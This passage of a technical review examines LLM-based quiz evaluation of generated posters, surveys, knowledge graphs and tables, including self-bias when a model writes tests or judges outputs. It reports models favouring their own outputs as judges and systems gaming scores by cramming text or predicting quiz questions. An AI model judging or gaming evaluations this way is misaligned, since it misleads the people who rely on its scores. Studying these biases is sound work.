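| GPT-4o, drawn as an image | 49 | 31 | 50 | 71 |
| PPTAgent | 40 | 12 | 36 | 37 |

The open models answered about half the questions correctly from almost any source, including the full paper. On verbatim questions, they beat the proprietary models for every generated poster, probably because they guessed where the stronger models replied "NA"; better reading is an unlikely explanation. Their scores make up half of the average and so hide real differences between posters. On verbatim questions, the authors' posters scored 27 points higher than the garbled ones with the proprietary readers, but only 15 points higher across all six readers.

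The interpretive questions have a different weakness, which is that readers can answer many of them from a bad poster. Proprietary readers answered 71% of them from the garbled posters, only 7 points less than from the authors' posters. A legible title may be enough to work out a paper's purpose and rule out the three wrong options. PPTAgent often left template text or large blanks on its posters, and readers still answered 37% of the questions from them.

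A result from a later poster generator supports the same conclusion. In *Any2Poster*, Vinaykumar, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed the component that recovers the source document's structure. Accuracy fell from 61% to 31% on verbatim questions, but only from 84% to 83% on interpretive ones. Either the posters kept the gist while losing half the details, or the readers didn't need much from the poster to answer interpretive questions. Running the quiz without posters would help distinguish these explanations, and it would take less computation than the original quiz because there would be no images to process.

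### What later versions changed

Tang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientPosterGen*, reused the PaperQuiz questions and the length formula. Their main results come from just two readers, GPT-4o mini and o3, so the open models no longer blur the differences. The generators in this table use GPT-5:

| Poster | Raw verbatim | Raw interpretive | Adjusted verbatim | Adjusted interpretive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
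| Author's poster | 61.3 | 75.2 | 116.0 | 142.1 |
| Web page written by GPT-5 | 66.3 | 78.9 | 109.9 | 130.9 |
| PosterAgent | 56.5 | 74.9 | 110.0 | 145.6 |
| EfficientPosterGen | 59.9 | 76.6 | 119.5 | 152.7 |

The web pages are an example of cramming. They have the highest raw scores, above even the authors' posters, but their multiplier implies that they are about 50% longer than the median author's poster. Tang and colleagues note that so much text forces the type to be very small, which makes the pages hard for people to read. After the adjustment for length, the web pages come last on both kinds of question.

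However, the formula doesn't detect bad layout. PosterAgent's text often ran outside its panels, and GPT-4o rated its layout 2.35 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for the authors' posters. PosterAgent still has the higher adjusted score on interpretive questions. A model will read overflowing text that a conference visitor might give up on.

Vinaykumar and colleagues made larger changes. Their benchmark has about 160 sources and adds news, fiction, teaching material and business documents, in formats that include slides, notebooks and videos. Each source has a 40-question quiz. They shuffle the answer options so that a model that tends to choose "A" gains no advantage, and they keep the "NA" rule.

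They also made raw accuracy the main score, which removes the protection against cramming. Their system averaged 87.3% across the eight formats, against 83.9% for GPT-5. Without knowing the posters' lengths, we can't tell whether the lead comes from choosing better content or including more of it.

In a separate test on papers, their adjusted score was exactly twice their raw score, so length doesn't explain their lead over PosterAgent there. But the lead is smaller than they report. They list PosterAgent's accuracy as 53.0% on verbatim questions and 49.2% on interpretive ones. In the original results, both figures are verbatim scores, the first with open readers and the second with proprietary readers. PosterAgent's interpretive score was 65.4%, which cuts the lead on those questions from 35 points to 19. The lead also depends on the choice of readers, since PosterAgent reached 78.4% with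 proprietary readers alone, less than 6 points behind.

### Human readers

There is little evidence that models can substitute for human readers of posters. Pang and colleagues had one PhD student take the quiz for five papers, with eight kinds of poster. They describe the student's scores as consistent with the models' but give no correlation. The check is harder to interpret because the evaluator instructions in their appendix are for rating each poster on six criteria and don't mention answering questions.

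Tang and colleagues showed five PhD students pairs of posters generated with GPT-5 and asked which they preferred. The students chose EfficientPosterGen in 67% of pairs and PosterAgent in 20%, with ties in the rest. The quiz also ranks EfficientPosterGen higher, but the students may have been reacting mainly to the overflowing text. They didn't compare the crowded web pages with anything, so we can't tell from their choices whether the length formula matches what people want.

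*Structsum Generation for Faster Text Comprehension* (2024) has better evidence, though for tables and mind maps. People answered 61.3% of questions correctly from mind maps, and the automatic answerer got 60.2%. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they may have failed on different questions. In a timed test with 12 volunteers, those who had a table answered about 43% faster than those who had only the text, and those who had a mind map answered about 32% faster. Saving time is the main reason to make a poster, and a timed quiz would measure it directly, whereas the length formula only estimates it.

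### SurveyBench

Surveys of a research field are much longer than posters, so an answerer needs help finding the relevant part. *SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested four survey-writing systems on 20 computer science topics, each with a published survey by human experts for comparison.

The survey evaluation uses two kinds of quiz. The general quiz has 22 templates for questions that suit any topic, such as how the survey defines it or which stages the field has passed through. For the topic-specific quiz, a language model writes questions and answers from technical paragraphs in human-written surveys. A program rejects answers that are vague, too short or too far from the wording of the paragraph. If too few questions pass, the program lowers its quality threshold in steps, so some topics may have weaker questions.

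To answer a question, GPT-4o-mini first picks promising sections from the survey's headings, and an embedding search adds individual paragraphs. A language model then answers using only these passages and lists the ones it used. Another step grades the answer from 0 to 10, and gives it zero if the passages don't support it. This guards against prior knowledge better than the "NA" rule in PaperQuiz, because it checks the answer against the passages instead of relying on the answering model to stick to them. However, the score doesn't show whether the search failed or the survey lacks the content.

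Sun and colleagues also had a language model rate the surveys' content from 1 to 5, with and without the human survey beside them:

| Survey written by | Rating alone | Rating beside human survey | Topic-specific quiz, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4.97 | 4.42 | 1.97 |
| LLM×MapReduce-V2 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 3.19 |
| AutoSurvey | 5.00 | 4.03 | 1.58 |
| SurveyForge | 5.00 | 4.03 | 1.48 |
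| Human experts | 4.94 | 5 (fixed) | 10 (fixed) |

Ratings given without a reference are useless for choosing a system, because everything scores close to 5 and the human surveys come last. SurveyForge has a perfect rating and the lowest quiz score. Showing the judge a human survey spreads the ratings out and puts the systems in nearly the same order as the quiz, with the top two swapped.

LLM×MapReduce-V2 may lead on the quiz partly because its surveys are by far the longest, and *SurveyBench* doesn't adjust for length.

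The low quiz scores may be less damning than they look, because the 10 for human experts is an assumption. The questions are drawn from human surveys, so those surveys are bound to contain the answers. One question asks how the arrangement of tiles and pixels in a rendering method relates to how CUDA, a system for programming graphics chips, organizes its work. Sun and colleagues treat the failure to answer it as a lack of associative reasoning, but the generated survey might just not have made that particular comparison. They had also told OpenAI Deep Research not to consult existing surveys, which makes such details harder to reproduce. A second human survey of the same topic would probably score well below 10, and that score would be a fairer target.

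The results of the general quiz are very different. A language model compares two answers to the same question, apparently one from the generated survey and one from the human survey, and the score is the generated survey's win rate. OpenAI Deep Research won 78% of the comparisons on a field's history and 69% on future directions, and won less than half only on performance results. Generated surveys therefore seem to cover the standard topics well but miss the details that particular experts chose to include. Sun and colleagues draw much the same distinction, and note that human authors sometimes leave out a section on the future, while the systems almost never do.

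### Recovering facts from a graph

A *knowledge graph* stores information as triples, each with a subject node, an object node and a relation linking them. Programs often search these graphs to answer questions, so a sensible test is whether a search can recover a given fact. Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a test, called MINE, in *KGGen*.

A language model wrote 100 articles of about 1,000 words, on subjects from history to psychology, and then listed 15 facts from each. The researchers checked by hand that every fact was in its article. For each graph, the test works as follows:

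1. An embedding model finds the nodes most similar to the fact.
2. A program collects these nodes, everything within two relations of them, and the relations themselves.
3. A language model decides whether the fact follows from this material alone, and answers 1 or 0.
4. The score is the percentage of the 15 facts that it accepts.

KGGen, the team's own system, averaged 66%. GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that also uses a language model, averaged 48%, and OpenIE, an older grammar-based program, averaged 30%. The test covered 1,500 facts, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

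However, part of KGGen's lead may come from the search. KGGen merges nodes with similar meanings, such as "vulnerable" and "weaknesses", which makes the graph denser, so a search that follows two relations returns more material. This helps programs that search the graph this way, but it doesn't necessarily mean that KGGen extracted more facts from the article.

The judge can also be lenient. In the paper's example, the fact is that decentralization gives cryptocurrency users more control over their funds. The KGGen graph has one triple for cryptocurrencies being decentralized and another for their providing control over funds. The judge accepted the fact, although neither triple attributes that control to decentralization. As with arXiv2Table's questions, a judge that always answered yes would give every graph full marks.

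MINE, PaperQuiz and the quizzes in *SurveyBench* measure only recall. Invented triples lower a graph's score only if they displace the correct ones in the search. A made-up result lowers a poster's score only if it misleads a reader on one of the questions. Detecting invented content would require questions written from the output and answered from the source, as in QuestEval.

### Questions from the source or from a human-made summary

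PaperQuiz and MINE take their questions from the source, while *SurveyBench* takes its topic-specific questions from existing human-made summaries. In *Structuring the Unstructured*, a review of systems that turn text into tables, graphs and charts, Deng, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that such outputs often have no single correct version. They favour using questions from the original text to test how much of its information survives.

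An advantage of questions written from the source paper is that a generated poster can outscore the author's. But these questions test how much of the paper a poster keeps, and a good poster leaves most of it out. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, o3 answered 94% of the verbatim questions from the full papers and 67% from the authors' posters. More than a quarter of the questions therefore concern details that the authors omitted or that o3 couldn't make out. The instructions for writing the questions require some on parameter settings and authorship, so a poster may lose a point for omitting the learning rate, even if its author would happily leave it out. Chen and colleagues had the same problem in 2017, when they scored news summaries with questions from the original articles.

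Questions from a human-made summary contain an expert's judgment of what matters but, like a reference table, give no credit for other good choices.

*Paper2Poster* tested the authors' posters and the generated ones with the same questions, so its data would allow a compromise. Researchers could report a generated poster's score separately for the questions that the author's poster answers and for those it doesn't. A generated poster that scored well only on the first group would cover much the same material as the author's. High scores on the second group would suggest that the poster covers different material or is crammed with text, and the length of the text would help to tell which.

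## Whether LLM-written questions favour some systems

A language model can write accurate questions and answer them correctly, but still choose or word them in a way that favours some systems. Researchers have looked for this problem in question answering, search, translation and coding, but not in table scoring. In most of those experiments, the systems being compared answer the questions themselves, whereas in table scoring they only produce tables, and a fixed answerer uses the tables to answer the questions. A system therefore gains nothing from being good at answering the questions, but it can still gain if they cover facts it tends to include, or if its wording is easier for the answerer to interpret.

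### Human and synthetic questions for the same systems

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compares human-written and LLM-written questions as tests of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a set of documents and a language model answers from what it finds. Of the four datasets, SQuAD and ASQA use Wikipedia, while Launchpad and Sales use documents from the software company Pega. Each has 94 to 100 human questions and 100 written by GPT-4o.

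In one experiment, the researchers fixed the answering model and tried four retrieval settings, such as passing it one, five or ten passages. In the other, they fixed the retrieval settings and tried five models (four for Sales). The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings from human and synthetic questions. All rows except the last compare models.

| Measure of answer quality | ASQA | SQuAD | Sales | Launchpad | Mean |
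|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.80 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.60 | 0.60 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Character edits | −0.60 | 0.60 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Embedding similarity | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rate of refusing to answer | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.35 | 0.45 |
| Faithfulness to the passages | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| Relevant passages ranked first | 0.80 | −0.60 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
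| Relevance of the answer | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| All measures, comparing models | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.33 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| All measures, comparing retrieval settings | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Synthetic questions were a reasonable guide to the best retrieval setting. Tau averaged 0.84 on BLEU and 0.67 on both ROUGE-L and embedding similarity, but only 0.08 on whether relevant passages came first. Synthetic questions were no better than chance, on average, for identifying the best model.

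Single cells in the table mean little, since tau between two random rankings of five models has a standard deviation of 0.41. Van Elburg and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had so few systems. The retrieval settings may also have been easier to rank, because more passages generally gave better answers. On the human side of the comparison, experts for the two Pega datasets edited answers that the company's own assistants had generated, so the reference answers may keep some of a model's style. That could have contributed to the reversed rankings on Sales, where all three measures based on shared words or characters have a tau of −1.

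The synthetic questions were also easier. Systems consistently scored higher on them, and one retrieved passage was often enough to answer them, while human questions tended to need several. For example, an ASQA user might ask how many state parks Virginia has, where the answer depends on the year, while a question generated by GPT-4o was about which award a particular actor won at a particular festival.

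For tables, comparing methods that all use the same model resembles the retrieval experiment, so the iterative method's lead in arXiv2Table is safer to trust than a claim that one model builds better tables than another. However, yes-or-no questions avoid comparing the wording of answers, where the rankings of models disagreed most.

### Search queries written by GPT-4

In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied a search competition that used 51 queries written by people, 18 by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older language model. They grouped the competing systems according to whether the systems used GPT models, T5, both or neither. When people judged the results, systems scored about 0.06 higher on GPT-4's queries than on the others, on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjustment for differences such as query length. Systems built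 on GPT gained the most from GPT-4's queries.

The evidence for that last finding is weaker than the evidence that synthetic queries are easier. Rahmani and colleagues saw it in plots of the systems' scores. They used a regression to test whether GPT-4 as a judge favours GPT-based systems, and found a small effect on one of two scores (0.032) and a non-significant effect on the other (0.018). The regression has no term for whether GPT-4's queries favour those systems, and 18 queries would be few for such a test. The researchers conclude that the bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons between systems.

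A table generator has no access to the questions, so any advantage would have to come from what it puts in the table. If GPT-4o tends to select the same aspects of a paper for tables as for questions, its tables will contain more of the answers.

### How Silencer defines and measures self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, define self-bias for a model that writes a whole test, with questions and correct answers. Tests differ in difficulty, so they first divide the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models:

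relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

Suppose a model scores 66% on a test it wrote, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human-written test, where the reference models also average 50%. Dividing its scores by those averages gives relative scores of 1.10 and 1.00, and its self-bias is the difference, 0.10.

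Seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some models did worse on generated tests than on the human ones, and Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training data that included the human tests. Such overlap matters for arXiv2Table too, because its reference tables come from published papers and a model that has memorised a table will score well whoever writes the questions.

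To find the causes, the researchers changed one part of the test at a time. They had each model reword human questions, supply the answers to human questions, or write questions that o3-mini, standing in for people, then reworded and answered.

| Source of bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the answer key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
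| Style of wording | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The three parts add up to more than the total self-bias, so the percentages are shares of their sum. Wrong answers matter most because a model that writes a false answer into the key will probably give the same answer when it takes the test, and that answer will count as correct.

This cause should almost disappear when the questions come from a trusted table. The correct answer to "Is 585 the size of Alpha?" is in the table cell, and the expert check of arXiv2Table found very few ungrounded questions. Questions from ordinary text are less reliable. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) checked 120 questions that a model wrote from textbooks and found 111 completely correct and 104 fully supported by the passage.

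### How well the remedies work

Yuan and colleagues tried three fixes to the tests. They pooled the topics that different models proposed, had the models reword one another's questions, and had each model correct its answer key using other models' answers. They then mixed tests from several models, either weighting them equally or giving more weight to tests whose results agreed with the mixture's. The last column gives the Pearson correlation with scores on human-written tests, averaged over the three tasks.

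| Test | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Self-bias, common sense | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One writer, no repairs | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.71 |
| One writer, all three repairs | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 | 0.74 |
| Repairs and equal mixing | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.83 |
| Repairs and weighted mixing | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.86 |

Mixing questions from several models accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, and much of its effect was dilution. If three models each write a third of the questions, each has an advantage on only a third of the test, so a self-bias of 0.100 would fall to about 0.033. The measured value with three writers and equal mixing was 0.031. With seven writers it was 0.008, somewhat lower than the 0.014 that dilution alone predicts. The weighting relies on the mixture being roughly right, so it would not detect a bias that most of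 the writers share. The whole procedure uses about 30% more tokens.

Self-bias under equal mixing stayed at 0.021 when the same models increased the number of questions per subtask from 50 to 200. Extra questions reduce random error, but they still reflect the preferences of the models that write them.

### Experiments that found no clear self-bias

In three tests from 2026, the model that wrote the test had little or no advantage. *DevBench* (2026) provides the strongest evidence. It used three models to write 684 coding tasks each. After adjusting for the ability of the models tested and the language and length of the code, it found a small advantage for models from the same family as the one that wrote the tasks, but this was not statistically significant.

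*SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand software versioning rules, also found no significant advantage for models on items written by their own family. But GPT-4.1's accuracy was 10 points higher on its own family's items (p ≈ 0.10). With only 60 items from each family, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), four model families wrote tests in which models had to spot anomalies in text, and none came first on its own test. That would happen about 32% of the time if the winner of each test were random, so it is weak evidence that the tests don't favour the family that wrote them. The paper also reports an average advantage near zero for all four families.

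These findings are compatible with Silencer's. Checking whether code passes or a version satisfies a rule gives a yes-or-no result, which makes the shared mistakes that caused most of the self-bias in Silencer less likely. Questions about table cells are closer to these checks than to open-ended questions.

### Writing the test and judging the answers

In translation, no answer key settles which output is best, so a model can favour itself both as test writer and as judge. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, translate them into English and judge the translations. They measured self-bias with ranks from 1 (best) to 3:

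self-bias = rank the model gives itself − average rank the other models give it

Negative values mean that it favours itself.

| Model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges translations of human-written texts | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writes the texts and judges the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

A separate scoring program judged the translations in the first row. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases amplify each other, because all three models favoured themselves more when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the texts. However, only Claude had its strongest self-bias when it did both. Gemini and GPT had a stronger self-bias when they only judged human-written texts. Xu and colleagues do not treat those two rows as directly comparable, because the human-written texts were different from the generated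 ones.

The combined bias was large enough to change the winner. Each model came first in its own benchmark, including Claude, which came last in both of the others.

Much of this comes from languages the models know poorly. Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara often degenerated into repeated words, and Gemini translated its own broken text better than its rivals did. Choosing the most varied quarter of each model's texts reduced the bias from test writing. Xu and colleagues also ran a chatbot test. In English and Korean, self-bias on this test was near zero for Gemini and Claude but about −0.2 for GPT-4.1, the same as GPT-4.1's in Bemba, although the paper describes self-bias in English and Korean as near zero.

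Literature-review tables are mostly in English, so garbled text is unlikely to be a problem. Judge bias is more relevant, because the answerer in a question probe is also judging another system's output, and it can still favour its own output when the questions are yes-or-no.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on single requirements, such as whether a text contains no commas. When an output failed a requirement, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the judge had produced it. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own output as with unrelated models' output. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a large ratio can still mean few errors.

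The effect on a table's score depends on how often the answerer wrongly answers "yes". Suppose an answerer scores two tables, one of which it generated itself, and each has a true score of 55%. If it makes this mistake on 3% of the questions that deserve a "no" for its own table and 2% for the other, its own table gains an advantage of less than half a point. If the rates are 22.5% and 15%, the advantage is 3.4 points. GPT-4o rarely made this mistake in arXiv2Table, but Wang and colleagues broke the results down by method and not by the model that built the tables, so their check can't show whether GPT-4o made it more often on its own tables.

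### How much a reference table limits the writer

Measuring recall against a human-made reference leaves the model that writes the questions little choice about what to ask. It has to cover every column and every cell, so it can't concentrate its questions on the aspects it would have chosen itself. The ten comparisons use random pairs of cells, which limits its choice there too.

The model writes the precision questions, by contrast, from the candidate table. If GPT-4o built that table, the questions use its own headings and abbreviations, which it may be better at matching to those in the reference. As in the invented example, one decision about whether headings match affects several answers, so a small preference for familiar headings could matter more than the error rate for single answers suggests.

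GPT-4o also wrote the requests in arXiv2Table, so when it builds the tables too, it is involved in every stage except the reference. The evaluator swaps described earlier don't rule out a resulting bias, because they never removed GPT-4o from both scoring roles at once.

The question writer has much more freedom with posters. For PaperQuiz, o3 picks details to ask about from a whole paper, and a poster generator built on o3 might pick many of the same ones. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about tests of written reports, where a competent system can often reproduce the list of facts that another language model wrote for the test.

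### Separate models

The obvious safeguard is to build the tables, write the questions and answer them with three models from different families, one for each role. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from their own families, though Llama and Mistral judges showed no such preference. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini in one role therefore only partly separates the roles.

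*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for question probes. The researchers' program scores reports by whether they answer 20 questions per topic, which a language model writes from relevant documents. They tested it against a system that predicts likely questions and writes its report to answer them. The researchers credit the combination of basing questions on documents and using different model families (Claude and Llama) with protecting the scores from this strategy, so the effect of using different families alone is unclear.

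Even with separation, LLM-written questions don't rank systems exactly as human-written ones do. Rankings based on Li and colleagues' questions had a tau of 0.73 with those based on human-written questions, so about 13% of pairs of systems changed order. When people had both written the questions and judged the reports, tau was 0.51, and about 25% of pairs changed order.

Another option is to use a panel of models. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference without removing it. For question writing, Majurski and Matuszek mixed questions from five models and used them to rank 13 models. The Spearman correlation with the ranking from human-written questions was 0.91 for multiple choice but 0.61 for open-ended questions. When a single model wrote the multiple-choice questions, the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.92, so the best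 single writer scored slightly higher than the mixture. GPT-4.1-mini wrote such long, detailed questions that almost every model got them right, so a capable model isn't necessarily a good question writer.

Researchers can also test for favouritism directly by having two models, A and B, each build tables and score both sets:

favouritism = (A's score for A's tables − B's score for A's tables) − (A's score for B's tables − B's score for B's tables)

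If A scores its own tables 55 and B scores them 52, while A scores B's tables 51 and B scores them 50, the result is (55 − 52) − (51 − 50) = 2 points. Real differences in quality and one evaluator's general leniency cancel out. The result doesn't show which of the two is biased. At the prices given earlier, each extra scoring run over the full arXiv2Table benchmark would cost roughly $5 to $110.

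### Exhaustive questions

Asking about every cell prevents the question writer from choosing convenient facts, but no experiment has measured how much bias this removes. In Silencer, the choice of questions accounted for 11% to 18% of the combined effects, which suggests a modest benefit for tests with answer keys. The benefit could be larger for posters and surveys, where the question writer has far more facts to choose from. It would also be harder to obtain, because listing every fact in a paper is harder than listing every cell in a table.

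### A human-written subset

People could write questions for a sample of the tables, ideally asking what they would want to know before choosing a dataset or method. Comparing how systems rank on these questions and on the LLM-written ones would reveal failures as large as the reversed rankings in the study by van Elburg and colleagues. Pega's *AI Lab* (2026) likewise recommends using synthetic questions alongside the few human ones a company usually has.

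Having people edit a model's questions isn't enough to show whether those questions favour some systems. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared a fully automatic evaluation of written answers with one in which people edited the model's list of facts and judged the answers. The two evaluations ranked systems similarly, with a tau of 0.89, but the editors may have stayed close to the list they were given. Agreement was much lower for single answers, with a tau of 0.30 to 0.44 across all combinations of topic and system.

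A small subset will miss small biases. If about half the answers are "yes", detecting a 2-point difference between human-written and LLM-written questions takes about 4,800 independent questions of each kind. At 27 questions per table, that is about 180 tables. In practice it takes more, because answers about the same table tend to be right or wrong together.
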